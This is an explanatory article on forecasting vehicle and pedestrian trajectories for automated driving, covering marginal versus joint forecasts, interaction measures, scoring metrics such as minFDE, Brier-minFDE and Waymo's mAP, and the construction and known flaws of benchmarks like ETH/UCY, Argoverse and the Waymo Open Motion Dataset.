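# Forecasting the paths of vehicles and pedestrians: benchmarks, simple baselines and the role of interaction

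## What a trajectory forecast is and why other agents matter

Trajectory forecasting, also called motion prediction, means predicting where moving people and vehicles will be over the next few seconds from their recent positions. Its main use is automated driving, where a computer must steer among cars, cyclists and pedestrians whose plans it cannot observe. An *agent* is any road user whose motion the system forecasts. The *ego vehicle* is the automated vehicle that makes the forecast and uses it to plan its own path.

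A bad forecast can lead to a crash. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, made contact with a pickup truck that was being towed backwards. Waymo recalled its software. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, which companies use to report defects to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes the risk as an incorrect prediction of another vehicle's future motion. The recall potentially affected 444 vehicles (NHTSA, 2024).

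### From sensors to steering

Engineers have usually split automated driving into three jobs, which *Scene Transformer* (Ngiam, Caine and colleagues, 2021) defines. Perception detects and tracks objects with sensors such as cameras and LiDAR (laser range-finding). Motion prediction forecasts what the other agents will do. Planning chooses a path for the ego vehicle through the moving scene. Most commonly, perception gives prediction a track of each object's past positions, and prediction gives planning a set of likely paths.

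According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025), this division has dominated since the DARPA Grand Challenges, driverless-vehicle races run by the US defence research agency. Some newer systems replace all three parts with a single network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Such a network produces no explicit forecast, which makes it harder to check how the system expects other road users to behave. Other designs keep the three parts and train them together.

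The split also has drawbacks for research on forecasting. Most benchmarks supply clean, complete tracks, which a real perception system cannot always deliver. They also treat the forecast as finished before planning starts. Ngiam and colleagues object that forecasting and planning depend on each other, because what the ego vehicle does next may change what the other agents do.

### The task in symbols

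Time runs in steps, and step 0 is the present. The position of agent $i$ at step $t$ is $p_i^t$, a point on the ground measured in metres. The agent's history $H_i$ is the list of its observed positions, and its future $T_i$ is the list of positions that follow:

$$H_i = (p_i^{-h+1}, \dots, p_i^{0}), \qquad T_i = (p_i^{1}, \dots, p_i^{F})$$

Here $h$ is the number of observed positions and $F$ is the number to forecast. The *horizon* is the time those $F$ steps cover. For a scene with $n$ agents, a model receives the histories $H_1, \dots, H_n$ and usually a map $M$, and it forecasts $T_i$ for one or more agents. Many models also receive each agent's speed, heading and type.

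*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of recorded traffic. The dataset records positions ten times a second. A model gets about one second of history and must forecast the next eight, so $F$ is 80. The map contains lane centres and boundaries, road edges, stop signs, crosswalks and speed bumps, along with the state of the traffic signals. Nearly half of the scenes hold more than 32 agents.

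### Why one forecast is not enough

The ego vehicle cannot directly observe other road users' intentions. It must act on uncertain inferences from motion cues, context and traffic rules (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*). A car approaching a junction at a steady speed may turn or go straight, and its last second of driving can look the same either way. A model that can give only one forecast and is trained to minimise average error will tend to place the car between the two roads.

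A *mode* is one distinct possible future, such as turning or going straight. *Mode Collapse Happens* (Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues, 2025) notes that the field has no agreed definition of "distinct". Some researchers separate modes by route (which lane the agent ends up in), some by manoeuvre (braking, accelerating, changing lane), and others by the outcome of an encounter (who yields).

To cover several modes, a model predicts $K$ candidate futures $\hat T_i^{1}, \dots, \hat T_i^{K}$ for agent $i$, often with $K = 6$, and gives each a probability $c_i^k$. The candidates may still cover fewer than $K$ modes. In *mode collapse*, a model outputs only the most likely future, or blends two distant ones into a path that nobody could drive.

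### Marginal and joint forecasts

With several agents in the scene, there are two different things to forecast. A *marginal* forecast gives the possible futures of one agent, and a *joint* forecast gives the possible futures of several agents in combination:

$$\text{marginal: } P(T_i \mid H_1, \dots, H_n, M) \qquad \text{joint: } P(T_1, \dots, T_n \mid H_1, \dots, H_n, M)$$

Both formulas use every agent's history, so a marginal model can take full account of the neighbours when it forecasts agent $i$, and Ettinger and colleagues point out that many do. Its output still does not show which future of agent $i$ goes with which future of agent $j$. Summing the joint forecast's probabilities gives the marginal forecasts, but the marginal forecasts are not enough to recover the joint one.

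Luo, Park and colleagues (2022), in *JFP*, give the example of two cars entering an intersection, each equally likely to go straight or turn left. Two of the four combinations are infeasible, but the two marginal forecasts, one for each car, don't show which. *MotionLM* (2023) lists recorded scenes where marginal forecasts go wrong. In one of them, the marginal forecasts send a turning vehicle into a crossing cyclist, while in the joint forecast the vehicle yields before it turns. Those scenes are hand-picked, but Luo and colleagues also measured the effect. On the Waymo dataset's interactive scenes, the marginal version of Scene Transformer, the model by Ngiam and colleagues, had an overlap rate (roughly, how often forecast paths run into each other) of 0.091, compared with 0.046 for the joint version.

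Joint forecasts take a lot of computation because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has 6 candidate futures, two agents have 36 combinations and ten have more than 60 million. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025), a review, describes the choice between joint and marginal modelling as a trade-off between a consistent scene and computational scale. It calls marginal modelling the pragmatic option, partly because standard benchmarks score each agent separately.

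### Two cars and one merge point

Suppose car A is driving up a ramp towards a main road, and car B is on the main road in the lane that A has to enter. At their present speeds they would reach the merge point together. Either A pulls in ahead of B, or B passes first and A pulls in behind.

Consider what A's own history can contribute. The ramp leads to one place, so A's route is nearly certain. What remains unknown is the timing, and a second of steady driving is compatible with both outcomes. The same holds for B. If the cars are evenly matched, the best marginal forecast for each is a half chance of going first and a half chance of going second. Both forecasts are then correct. A planner that multiplies them together, as if the cars decided independently, gets the third column of this table:

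| A goes | B goes | Product of the marginal forecasts | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | second | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| second | first | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| first | first | 0.25 | 0 |
| second | second | 0.25 | 0 |

Half of the probability falls on a crash or a standoff. An ego vehicle following B would have to account for that crash. Konstantinidis, Dallari Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *From Marginal to Joint Predictions*, say the likely results are needlessly hard braking, overcautious driving or, worse, an unsafe plan based on a false assumption.

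Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) tested almost exactly this scene with human drivers in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*. Nine pairs of people sat at linked screens, each person controlling one car's accelerator and brake as two lanes became one. Neither car had the right of way. The starting positions and speeds varied across eleven conditions, with 90 trials in each. When neither driver had an advantage, each side went first almost equally often. In five of the other ten conditions, the same side went first in every trial that did not end in a collision, and in the remaining five, one side went first far more often. A driver on course to arrive further ahead was more likely to go first.

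So the two histories together can largely determine who goes first, which either one alone leaves open. The experiment probably makes them look more informative than they are, because the experimenters deliberately avoided starting conditions near the line where the advantage passes from one driver to the other. Real ramps also have priority rules, which should favour B. When the drivers are evenly matched, even complete knowledge of both histories predicts who goes first no better than chance, though a joint forecast still includes the fact that one of them will.

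Forecast errors matter more when A is the ego vehicle, because it must predict whether B will make room. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) tested planners on an on-ramp merge, with 20 runs each. Three of the planners it compared against forecast how the other car would respond to the ego vehicle's plan, but their forecasts were too optimistic, so they underestimated the danger and collided in 15 to 25% of runs. That is only three to five collisions per planner, but it shows that a forecast can include the other car's reaction and still get it wrong.

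### What counts as interaction

*Interaction* here means the effect of one agent's presence or motion on what another agent does. Hugenholtz and colleagues use a narrower definition from *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and Nathanael, 2020), which requires at least two road users whose behavior can be attributed to the possibility that both intend to occupy the same space at the same time. Lanes and traffic rules keep most pairs of vehicles from meeting this definition. Hugenholtz and colleagues also leave out cars that are only following one another, and focus on merges and crossings.

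Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, turned the idea into a number. They compared a forecast for car B with a second forecast for B that also takes A's future path as given. The further apart the two forecasts are, the more A matters to B. Averaged over the paths that A might take, the difference is

$$I(T_A, T_B) = \sum_{T_A} P(T_A)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P(T_B \mid T_A)\,\|\,P(T_B)\big]$$

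where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. In the evenly matched merge, learning that A goes first raises the chance that B goes second from one half to certainty, and the score is one bit. For two cars on unconnected streets it is zero. Across nearly nine million pairs of agents in Waymo's own driving data, high scores were rare. On this measure a closely following car does interact with the car in front, because it must respond when that car brakes.

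The measure gives a high score to two cars that slow down side by side at a red light, although both are reacting to the light. Tolstaya and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish this correlation from one car influencing the other. This limitation matters for every later claim about interaction.

### How traffic differs from a crowd

Forecasting research also studies people walking in public spaces, but results from one setting do not automatically apply to the other. Pedestrians in a square have no lanes to follow, whereas Wang and colleagues describe driving as a structured setting, with roads, lanes, rules and a consistent goal of getting from one point to another.

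The size of a forecast error depends on speed. In eight seconds, a car at 50 km/h covers about 111 metres, and a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 11. If each moves a tenth faster than forecast, the predicted position after eight seconds is off by about 11 metres for the car and one metre for the walker.

Cars are also much less free to turn than pedestrians. At 50 km/h, a driver who keeps the sideways acceleration to 3 metres per second squared needs a curve with a radius of about 64 metres, whereas a pedestrian can reverse direction within a step or two. Much of the uncertainty about a car's path is therefore about how far along its lane it will be at a given time and, at junctions, which route it will take. A pedestrian could head in any direction, but a short sidestep is often enough to avoid someone, so an encounter may shift a pedestrian's path by less than a metre.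 A car that lets another in can end up a full car length or more behind where it would otherwise have been.

### Two simple baselines and the question they raise

Two simple methods, in their basic form, use no information about other agents. The *constant-velocity model* extends an agent's path at its current speed and direction. The *nearest-neighbour baseline* finds the past trajectories in the training data that are most similar to the agent's and copies how they continued.

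The merging experiment is close to the worst case for the constant-velocity model. Siebinga and colleagues chose all their starting conditions so that two cars at constant speed would collide, so the model would have forecast a crash in each of the 990 trials, but the drivers crashed in 28. The model suits ordinary traffic far better, since, as Ettinger and colleagues observe, vehicles usually drive straight at a constant speed.

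Tolstaya and colleagues provide an early estimate of how much knowledge of other agents improves a forecast. Their model already had the histories of the surrounding agents. When they also gave it the true future of one other car, its average error, weighted by the probability of each candidate path, fell by about 10%. A score that counts only the best of six candidates improved by 3%. No real system has access to another car's future, and these averages combine rare merges with many pairs of cars that don't affect each other.

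In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) found that the leading models they tested on standard pedestrian and driving benchmarks used only the past of the agent being forecast, even though all of them were built to exploit interaction. They acknowledge that interactions, though sparse and brief, can be crucial when they occur.

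## How forecasts are scored

Tolstaya and colleagues measured the benefit of knowing another car's future, and the result depended on the score they used. In most benchmarks, the organisers hide the recorded future, a model submits up to $K$ candidate futures for each case, and a program compares them with what the agent did.

### Distance errors

The simplest scores are distances in metres. For candidate $k$ of agent $i$, the *average displacement error* (ADE) is the mean gap between the forecast and true positions over the horizon. The *final displacement error* (FDE) is the gap at the last step:

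$$\mathrm{ADE}_i^k = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{t=1}^{F} \lVert \hat p_i^{\,k,t} - p_i^t \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{FDE}_i^k = \lVert \hat p_i^{\,k,F} - p_i^F \rVert$$

Here $\hat p_i^{\,k,t}$ is the position that candidate $k$ gives for step $t$. When a model submits several candidates, most benchmarks keep only the best one and average its error over all agents:

$$\mathrm{minADE}_i = \min_{k} \mathrm{ADE}_i^k, \qquad \mathrm{minFDE}_i = \min_{k} \mathrm{FDE}_i^k$$

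Picking the best candidate requires the true future, so a vehicle on the road could not do it.

Two major benchmarks compute minADE differently. *Argoverse* (Chang, Lambert and colleagues, 2019), a public driving dataset, uses the ADE of the candidate with the lowest FDE, in order to judge a single best forecast. Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* challenge uses the lowest ADE among the candidates. If one candidate has an ADE of 1.0 metres and an FDE of 3 metres, and another has an ADE of 1.2 metres and an FDE of 2 metres, minADE is 1.0 metres under Waymo's rule and 1.2 metres under Argoverse's. For the same forecasts, the Argoverse figure is never lower than Waymo's. Papers use the name minADE for both measures. *LANet* (2025) follows the Argoverse rule, and *Recover to Predict* (2026) uses the lowest ADE.

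The *miss rate* is the share of cases in which no candidate ends close enough to the true position. On Argoverse, "close enough" means within 2 metres:

$$\mathrm{MR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{minFDE}_i > 2\ \text{m}\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of agents and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An error of 3 metres and an error of 30 both count as one miss, so a few wild forecasts cannot dominate the result.

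### Scores that use the probabilities

None of these scores takes account of the probability $c_i^k$ that a model gives each candidate. The *negative log-likelihood* (NLL) does. It applies to models that spread probability around each forecast position instead of naming a single point. Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026), in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, write it for a whole trajectory as

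$$\mathrm{NLL}_i = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_i^k \prod_{t=1}^{F} f_i^{\,k,t}(p_i^t)$$

where $f_i^{\,k,t}$ is the probability density of candidate $k$ at step $t$. Lower is better. Take one candidate and its endpoint alone, with the density in the shape of a circular bell curve. If the standard deviation is 1 metre, the score is 1.8 when the forecast is exactly right and 6.3 when it is 3 metres off. With a standard deviation of 3 metres, the scores are 4.0 and 4.5. A confident model does better if it is right and much worse if it is wrong.

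Some models produce only sample trajectories, with no density. For these, researchers usually place a small bell curve on each sample and add the curves up, a method called kernel density estimation. Each recording contains only one of the futures that could have happened. A model that gives half its probability to a reasonable turn the driver did not take therefore gets a worse NLL, whereas minFDE does not penalize the unused candidate.

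*Brier-minFDE* is a compromise that keeps the best-of-$K$ rule and adds a penalty for low confidence in the best candidate:

$$\mathrm{Brier\text{-}minFDE}_i = \mathrm{minFDE}_i + (1 - c_i^{k^*})^2$$

where $k^*$ is the candidate with the lowest endpoint error. If that candidate ends 1 metre from the truth, the score is 1.01 when the model gave it a probability of 0.9 and 1.81 when the probability was 0.1. The penalty can never exceed 1. Wang and colleagues describe variants that add the negative logarithm of the probability, up to a cap, in place of the square.

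*Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023), which describes the successor dataset, ranks models by Brier-minFDE, and the penalty can change the order. In December 2022 BANet led with 1.92, ahead of a version of GANet with 1.96, even though GANet had the lower minFDE (1.34 metres against 1.36). Subtracting minFDE from Brier-minFDE gives the average penalty, which was 0.56 for BANet and 0.62 for GANet. A model that gave all six candidates a probability of one sixth would have a penalty of 0.69. So even the leading model's probabilities were only modestly better than equal ones, though some of the penalty is unavoidable when the future is truly uncertain.

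### Average precision, step by step

Waymo ranks entries by a score borrowed from object detection, the task of finding objects in images. Ettinger and colleagues introduced it for forecasting because minADE does not evaluate a model's confidence. In the interaction challenge, a model may submit up to six joint forecasts, each with a confidence, for a pair of agents. A single agent is scored the same way, as a group of one.

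Waymo first sorts the cases by type of road user. A car paired with a cyclist counts as a cyclist case, since cyclists are rarer. Waymo then sorts the cases of each type into eight buckets, based on the true path of one of the two agents: straight, straight-left, straight-right, left, right, left U-turn, right U-turn or stationary. Every bucket has equal weight in the final average, so rare U-turns count as much as driving straight.

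Next, each candidate is either a hit or a miss. Waymo measures the endpoint error separately along the agent's direction of travel and across it, since the wrong lane is a different mistake from the wrong speed. The limits grow with the time ahead and with the agent's speed $v$ at the moment of the forecast. The speed enters through a scale factor:

$$\mathrm{scale}(v) = 0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{v - 1.4}{11 - 1.4} \qquad \text{for } 1.4 \le v \le 11 \text{ m/s}$$

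The scaling factor is 0.5 below 1.4 metres per second and 1 above 11, and it rises linearly in between. At 6.2 metres per second (about 22 km/h), halfway between these speeds, the factor is 0.75. The limits at 8 seconds are then $0.75 \times 3 = 2.25$ metres sideways and $0.75 \times 6 = 4.5$ metres lengthwise.

| Time ahead | Full limits (sideways / lengthwise) | Limits at 6.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
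| 3 s | 1.0 m / 2.0 m | 0.75 m / 1.5 m |
| 5 s | 1.8 m / 3.6 m | 1.35 m / 2.7 m |
| 8 s | 3.0 m / 6.0 m | 2.25 m / 4.5 m |

Rahmani and colleagues give 2 metres as a typical threshold for the Waymo dataset, but that does not match these rules. A forecast that leaves this car 4 metres too far back in the right lane is a hit for Waymo but would be a miss under Argoverse's 2-metre circle. Because Waymo's limits depend on initial speed, a car waiting at a red light gets the tightest ones, although nobody can tell from its history when it will move off. A joint candidate is a hit only if both agents fall within their limits.

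Waymo then ranks all the candidates in a bucket by confidence and works down the list. *Precision* is the share of candidates so far that are hits, and *recall* is the share of cases that already have a hit. In Waymo's example, one pair of agents has four joint candidates with confidences of 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the second is a hit. After the first candidate, precision and recall are both zero. After the second, precision is 50% and recall is 100%. The *average precision* is the area under the curve of precision against recall, which is 0.5 here. If the correct candidate had been ranked first, the score would have been 1. The confidences need not add up to one, because only their order matters. The *mean average precision* (mAP) is the average over the buckets.

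*Soft mAP* ignores duplicate hits, whereas standard mAP allows one hit per case and counts any others as errors. Suppose a bucket holds two cases, and the model has two hits on the first, with confidences 0.6 and 0.5, and one hit on the second, with confidence 0.4. The average precision is 0.83 under standard mAP and 1 under soft mAP. Waymo's final ranking averages soft mAP over forecasts at 3, 5 and 8 seconds and over the three types of road user.

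### What best-of-K scoring hides

Suppose a model predicts only that a car will end up somewhere in the next 60 metres of its lane, with every point equally likely. One guess in the middle is wrong by 15 metres on average. With six evenly spaced guesses the average minFDE is 2.5 metres, and with twenty it is 0.75 metres, even though the model has no more information about the car. In the same way, a constant-velocity model's minFDE can only fall when it may submit several sampled directions.

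Real results show the same effect. On Argoverse, Chang and colleagues found that a nearest-neighbour baseline had an FDE of 7.88 metres with one guess and a minFDE of 3.29 metres with six. A neural network that used information about neighbouring cars, but could make only one guess, had an FDE of 4.95 metres. The baseline's error was a third lower than the network's when it had six guesses, but more than 50% higher when it had one. On Waymo's data, Ettinger and colleagues found that minADE kept falling as they allowed more guesses, while mAP peaked at three guesses for the 3- and 5-second forecasts and at six for the 8-second forecasts.

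Best-of-$K$ scoring also ignores the poor candidates. Chang and colleagues point out that a model with five good forecasts gets the same error as a model with one good forecast and four bad ones. They proposed an extra score, *drivable area compliance*, which is the share of candidates that stay on the drivable part of the map. With six guesses, 13% of the nearest-neighbour baseline's candidates left that area. Pruning with the map cut this to 6%, but minFDE fell only from 3.29 to 3.19 metres. The difference matters for planning because a planner might brake for any of those stray paths.

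*MGF* (2024) also measures diversity as the average distance between a model's own candidates, both along the whole path and at the end. These measures take every candidate into account but don't depend on the true future, so random scatter would score very well. That is a good reason to use them only alongside ADE and FDE, as *MGF* does.

How far apart a model should place its candidates depends on the score. Under minFDE, placing several candidates close together around the likeliest outcome can help, because the score improves whenever the closest candidate is nearer to the true endpoint. Under mAP, a second candidate inside the same limits adds nothing, so it is better placed elsewhere. Knoche and colleagues argue that researchers have come to design models for one score or the other, and they separated the forecast from the choice of what to submit. They retrained *DONUT* (2025), a strong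 model on Argoverse 2, to minimise a form of NLL, then drew many sample endpoints from its forecast distribution. For minFDE, they chose the six points that minimised the expected distance from a sample to the nearest chosen point. For soft mAP, they repeatedly picked the endpoint most likely to be a hit in a place that no earlier pick covered.

On Waymo's single-agent test set, the same network with the same weights had a soft mAP of 0.502 and a minFDE of 1.33 metres under the coverage rule, and 0.165 and 1.03 metres under the distance rule. Compared with a dozen other entries, it ranked first on soft mAP and last on minFDE with the coverage rule, and the reverse with the distance rule. The selection step also changed which training method looked best. Before selection, the usual "winner-takes-all" training, which corrects only the candidate nearest the truth, had a minFDE of 1.05 metres,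 against 1.22 for one of the NLL versions. After selection, the NLL version led with 1.02 against 1.08. These results come only from Waymo's data, and the winning NLL variant tended to overfit in preliminary runs on Argoverse 2. They are still a strong reason to distrust small gaps between leaderboard entries that use different selection rules.

### What marginal scoring hides

In the recording of cars A and B at the merge point, A goes first and B yields. A model submits two joint candidates, "both go" and "both yield". For each car, the endpoints of going and yielding are 20 metres apart.

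| Candidate | Error for A | Error for B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go | 0 m | 20 m | 10 m |
| Both yield | 20 m | 0 m | 10 m |

Marginal scoring picks the best candidate separately for each car. It takes A's path from "both go" and B's from "both yield", and the minFDE is zero. Yet the model has predicted a crash and a standoff, and nothing else. Joint scoring must choose one row for both cars, which gives a joint minFDE of 10 metres. In symbols, the minimum and the average over the $n$ agents change places:

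$$\text{marginal: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_k \mathrm{FDE}_i^k \qquad \text{joint: } \min_k \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{FDE}_i^k$$

The joint figure can never be lower than the marginal one. Its names include scene-level minFDE, JFDE (with JADE for the average error) and, on Argoverse 2, avgMinFDE. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces the older marginal scores to the early competitions, which mostly asked for forecasts of individual agents. Argoverse's *Motion Forecasting* guide now describes one challenge that scores a single chosen agent and another that scores several. According to *SRefiner* (2025), the miss rate in the multi-agent challenge is the share of agents who are more than 2 metres off in the best joint candidate. Waymo is stricter, since one badly placed agent makes the whole pair a miss.

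Ettinger and colleagues made an early comparison of marginal and joint forecasts on Waymo's interactive scenes, training the same simple neural network once for each. To score the marginal version, they combined its six candidates per agent into 36 pairs and kept the six with the highest product of probabilities. On joint minADE for vehicles, the two versions had the same error at 3 seconds (0.65 metres). At 8 seconds, far enough ahead for the cars' choices to matter, the joint version's error was about 8% lower, at 3.81 metres against 4.16.

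Pedestrian research relied on marginal scores for longer than vehicle research did. In *Joint Metrics Matter*, Weng, Hoshino and colleagues (2023) tested seven published models on ETH/UCY, which consists of five recorded scenes of people walking, and on drone recordings from the Stanford campus. They used the standard protocol, in which a model observes 3.2 seconds of movement and submits 20 candidate paths for the next 4.8 seconds. They reused the original trained models where possible and gave none of them a map.

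Joint errors are reported to be about twice the marginal ones. On ETH/UCY, the ratio across the seven models ranged from 1.1 to 2.0 for average error and from 1.1 to 2.4 for final error. For AgentFormer, which was built to forecast people together, average error rose from 0.233 metres (marginal) to 0.384 (joint), and final error from 0.393 to 0.749. The ranking of the models also changed. MemoNet had the lowest marginal errors but came third on both joint scores.

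The gap between marginal and joint error grows with the number of people in the scene. In the emptiest scene, with 1.4 people on average, AgentFormer's average error was 0.451 metres marginally and 0.482 jointly. In the densest, with about 26 people, the errors were 0.254 and 0.622 metres. Some of that increase would occur even if people did not affect one another. If 25 people moved independently, each with two equally likely paths, a perfect model that drew 20 scenes at random would almost always include each person's true path in at least one of them, so its marginal error would be close to zero. Its best single scene would still get only about 17 of the 25 people right. A large gap in a crowded scene therefore doesn't prove that a model predicts interactions poorly.

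Better evidence comes from a change Weng and colleagues made to AgentFormer's training. They added a term to the training objective that rewards accuracy on the best joint candidate, without changing the network. Joint errors fell by 7% and 10%, to 0.357 and 0.672 metres, while marginal errors rose slightly, to 0.245 and 0.414. The gain did not increase with crowd size. JADE fell by about 22% in a scene with 2.7 people on average, by 15% in one with 5.9 and by 5% in the densest, and it did not improve in the emptiest. The same change to a second model, View Vertically, cut joint errors by 4% and 7%. So both models could represent joint futures better than they did with their original training.

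Later work has confirmed that marginal and joint error can move in opposite directions. *SRA* (2026) adds a correction module to existing forecasters of basketball, soccer and American football players. On basketball and soccer, the module reduced joint error for every forecaster, by up to 5.9%. On football, one of the three forecasters improved on marginal error but got worse on joint error, and this held over three evaluation runs.

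Joint error also has a limit. *Coherent Multi-Agent Trajectory Forecasting in Team Sports with CausalTraj* (2025) states that it measures the accuracy of the joint forecast, but coherence only indirectly. A joint minFDE of 10 metres may mean that the model got the order of two merging cars wrong, or that it got the order right but both cars ended up 10 metres further on than forecast. Hugenholtz and colleagues criticise Waymo's joint scores on similar grounds, and argue for direct measures of whether a model predicted the outcome of an encounter.

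### Collisions and overlaps

Another way to test a joint forecast is to check whether its agents collide. Weng and colleagues define the *collision rate* as the share of people whose forecast path comes within 0.2 metres of someone else's at the same time and in the same candidate. Averaged over all 20 candidates, AgentFormer's rate on ETH/UCY fell from 6.3% to 5.4% with joint training, compared with 0.5% in the recordings. Weng and colleagues present the drop as evidence that joint training improves the modelling of interaction, but their other results are less clear. AgentFormer's second collision figure, which the table's heading assigns to the best joint candidate alone, rose from 14.8% to 15.9%. View Vertically's average rate also rose, from 7.7% to 8.8%, although its joint errors fell.

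Unlike the distance errors, a collision rate does not measure how accurate a forecast is. A model that forecast everyone standing still would have almost no collisions. The rate is also meaningful only where contact is abnormal, and *SRA* leaves it out because players in these sports often bump into one another.

For vehicles, Waymo uses the *overlap rate*, which treats each agent as a rectangle of its real length and width. The metric scores only the joint candidate with the highest confidence. Each case counts as at most one overlap, which occurs if either forecast agent's rectangle touches the other's or any other object that was visible when the forecast began. The other objects follow their recorded paths, so the metric can penalise a reasonable forecast. If a model predicts that a car will pull out but the real car waited, the recorded traffic drives through the forecast car, although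 a real driver would have braked.

Ettinger and colleagues also computed an overlap rate for agents forecast one at a time, comparing each forecast with the recorded positions of all other agents. With the constant-velocity model, 38.4% of vehicle forecasts overlapped another agent at some point in the 8 seconds on the standard validation scenes, and 44.2% did on the interactive scenes. With a small neural network, the rates were 27.9% and 36.3%. Neither model takes other agents into account, so the network's lower rates must come from better forecasts of each vehicle on its own. A fall in overlaps is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned how road users respond to each other.

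## The benchmarks and how their scenes were chosen

The constant-velocity model's forecasts overlapped other agents more often on Waymo's interactive scenes than on its standard ones. The model was the same, so the difference came from the choice of scenes. Every average error also depends on where the cameras were and which moments the organisers kept.

### Recordings of people on foot

Pedestrian research relies heavily on ETH/UCY, which combines two small collections of video shot from above. Researchers at ETH Zurich filmed two of the scenes, ETH and Hotel. Researchers at the University of Cyprus (UCY) filmed the other three. Univ shows a crowd of students, and Zara1 and Zara2 show a stretch of pavement outside a clothes shop. About 1,500 people appear in the five scenes.

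In the standard task, the model is given eight positions, 0.4 seconds apart, as 3.2 seconds of history and predicts the next twelve, a horizon of 4.8 seconds. Researchers train on four scenes and test on the fifth, repeat this for each choice of test scene, and report the mean of the five errors.

The Stanford Drone Dataset is larger than ETH/UCY and contains drone video of eight places on the Stanford campus, where pedestrians share the paths with cyclists, skateboarders and the occasional car or golf cart. Most papers use the same history and horizon as for ETH/UCY but report errors in pixels instead of metres, so errors on the two benchmarks can't be compared directly.

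TrajNet++, a benchmark by Kothari, Kreiss and Alahi, draws on several pedestrian recordings and sorts its test scenes by how one main pedestrian moves. That pedestrian stands nearly still, walks in a way that a simple linear filter predicts well, changes course near other people, or changes course with nobody near. The third type is divided further into following someone, avoiding a collision, walking in a group and other cases. The sorting uses the recorded future, so a vehicle could not do it on the road, but it lets researchers see whether a model's advantage comes from the scenes where people affect one another, which a single average cannot show.

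### Known problems with ETH/UCY

ETH/UCY is small, and its reported average weights five scenes equally, although the emptiest has a few hundred test paths and the densest more than 20,000. A handful of people in the emptiest scene can therefore change the average. Training on four scenes and testing on the fifth is also a weaker test than it sounds. Zara1 and Zara2 show the same pavement, so a model tested on one has already trained on the other.

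Papers also prepare the data differently. The video of the ETH scene runs faster than real time. Some researchers correct for this by treating six frames as 0.4 seconds, while others use ten frames. Twelve steps cover 72 frames in the first version and 120 in the second. The same walker therefore travels two thirds farther in the second, and errors tend to grow with distance. Some widely used code also discards moments when only one person is in view, which removes many of the easiest cases.

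The code released with Trajectron++, a widely used forecasting model from 2020, had a more serious flaw. It computed each pedestrian's speed at the last observed moment with a formula that also used the next position, which is part of the future path the model has to predict. Papers that reused the code could contain the same flaw.

Finally, the test scene's recorded futures are public, so a researcher can choose settings that happen to suit it. The driving benchmarks avoid this by hiding theirs.

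### Five driving datasets

*nuScenes* consists of 20-second recordings from Boston and Singapore. *Argoverse 1*, by Chang and colleagues, comes from Miami and Pittsburgh, and *Argoverse 2* from six US cities. Sensors on moving cars recorded the traffic in these three datasets and in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. *INTERACTION* instead uses drone footage of a few sites, such as roundabouts, in four countries.

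| Dataset | Recorded time | Roads covered | History | Horizon | Agent types to forecast | Agents scored per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 5.5 h | not given | 2 s | 6 s | vehicles | 1 |
| Argoverse 1 | 320 h | 290 km | 2 s | 3 s | vehicles | 1 |
| Argoverse 2 | 763 h | 2,220 km | 5 s | 6 s | cars, buses, motorcyclists, cyclists, pedestrians | 1, or several jointly |
| INTERACTION | 16.5 h | 2 km | 1 s | 3 s | vehicles | 1, or several jointly |
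| Waymo | 574 h | 1,750 km | 1 s | 8 s | vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians | up to 8, or 2 jointly |

Most of the sizes come from comparisons that Ettinger et al. and Wilson et al. made for their own datasets. *SHARP* (2026), a paper on forecasting from short histories, confirms that Argoverse 1 and nuScenes each score one designated agent per case.

The table gives hours because counts of "scenes" are misleading. Ettinger and colleagues list 1,000 segments for nuScenes, while Wilson and colleagues list 41,000 scenarios of 8 seconds. Without overlap, those scenarios would last 91 hours, but nuScenes has 5.5 hours of recordings, so they must reuse the same footage many times. Similarly, Knoche and colleagues count about 487,000 training scenes, 44,000 validation scenes and 45,000 test scenes from Waymo's 104,000 clips of 20 seconds. Argoverse 2 has 250,000 scenarios of 11 seconds with no overlap,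 so they total the full 763 hours.

The mix of road users also differs. In one experiment on an early release of Argoverse 2, Wilson and colleagues had 9,955 test cases: 8,713 cars, 677 pedestrians, 439 buses, 87 cyclists and 39 motorcyclists. An average over those cases mostly reflects performance on cars, and the result for motorcyclists is based on only 39 cases. Waymo weights its three types of road user equally, which prevents cars from dominating the average.

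Waymo's maps include the state of traffic signals. The map attributes that Wilson and colleagues list for Argoverse 2 cover lanes, painted markings, drivable areas and crossings, but not signals. A model on Argoverse 2 can therefore learn that a light is red only from how other cars behave. Neighbouring cars may improve its forecast even when they have no effect on the agent, so experiments that remove them should be interpreted with care.

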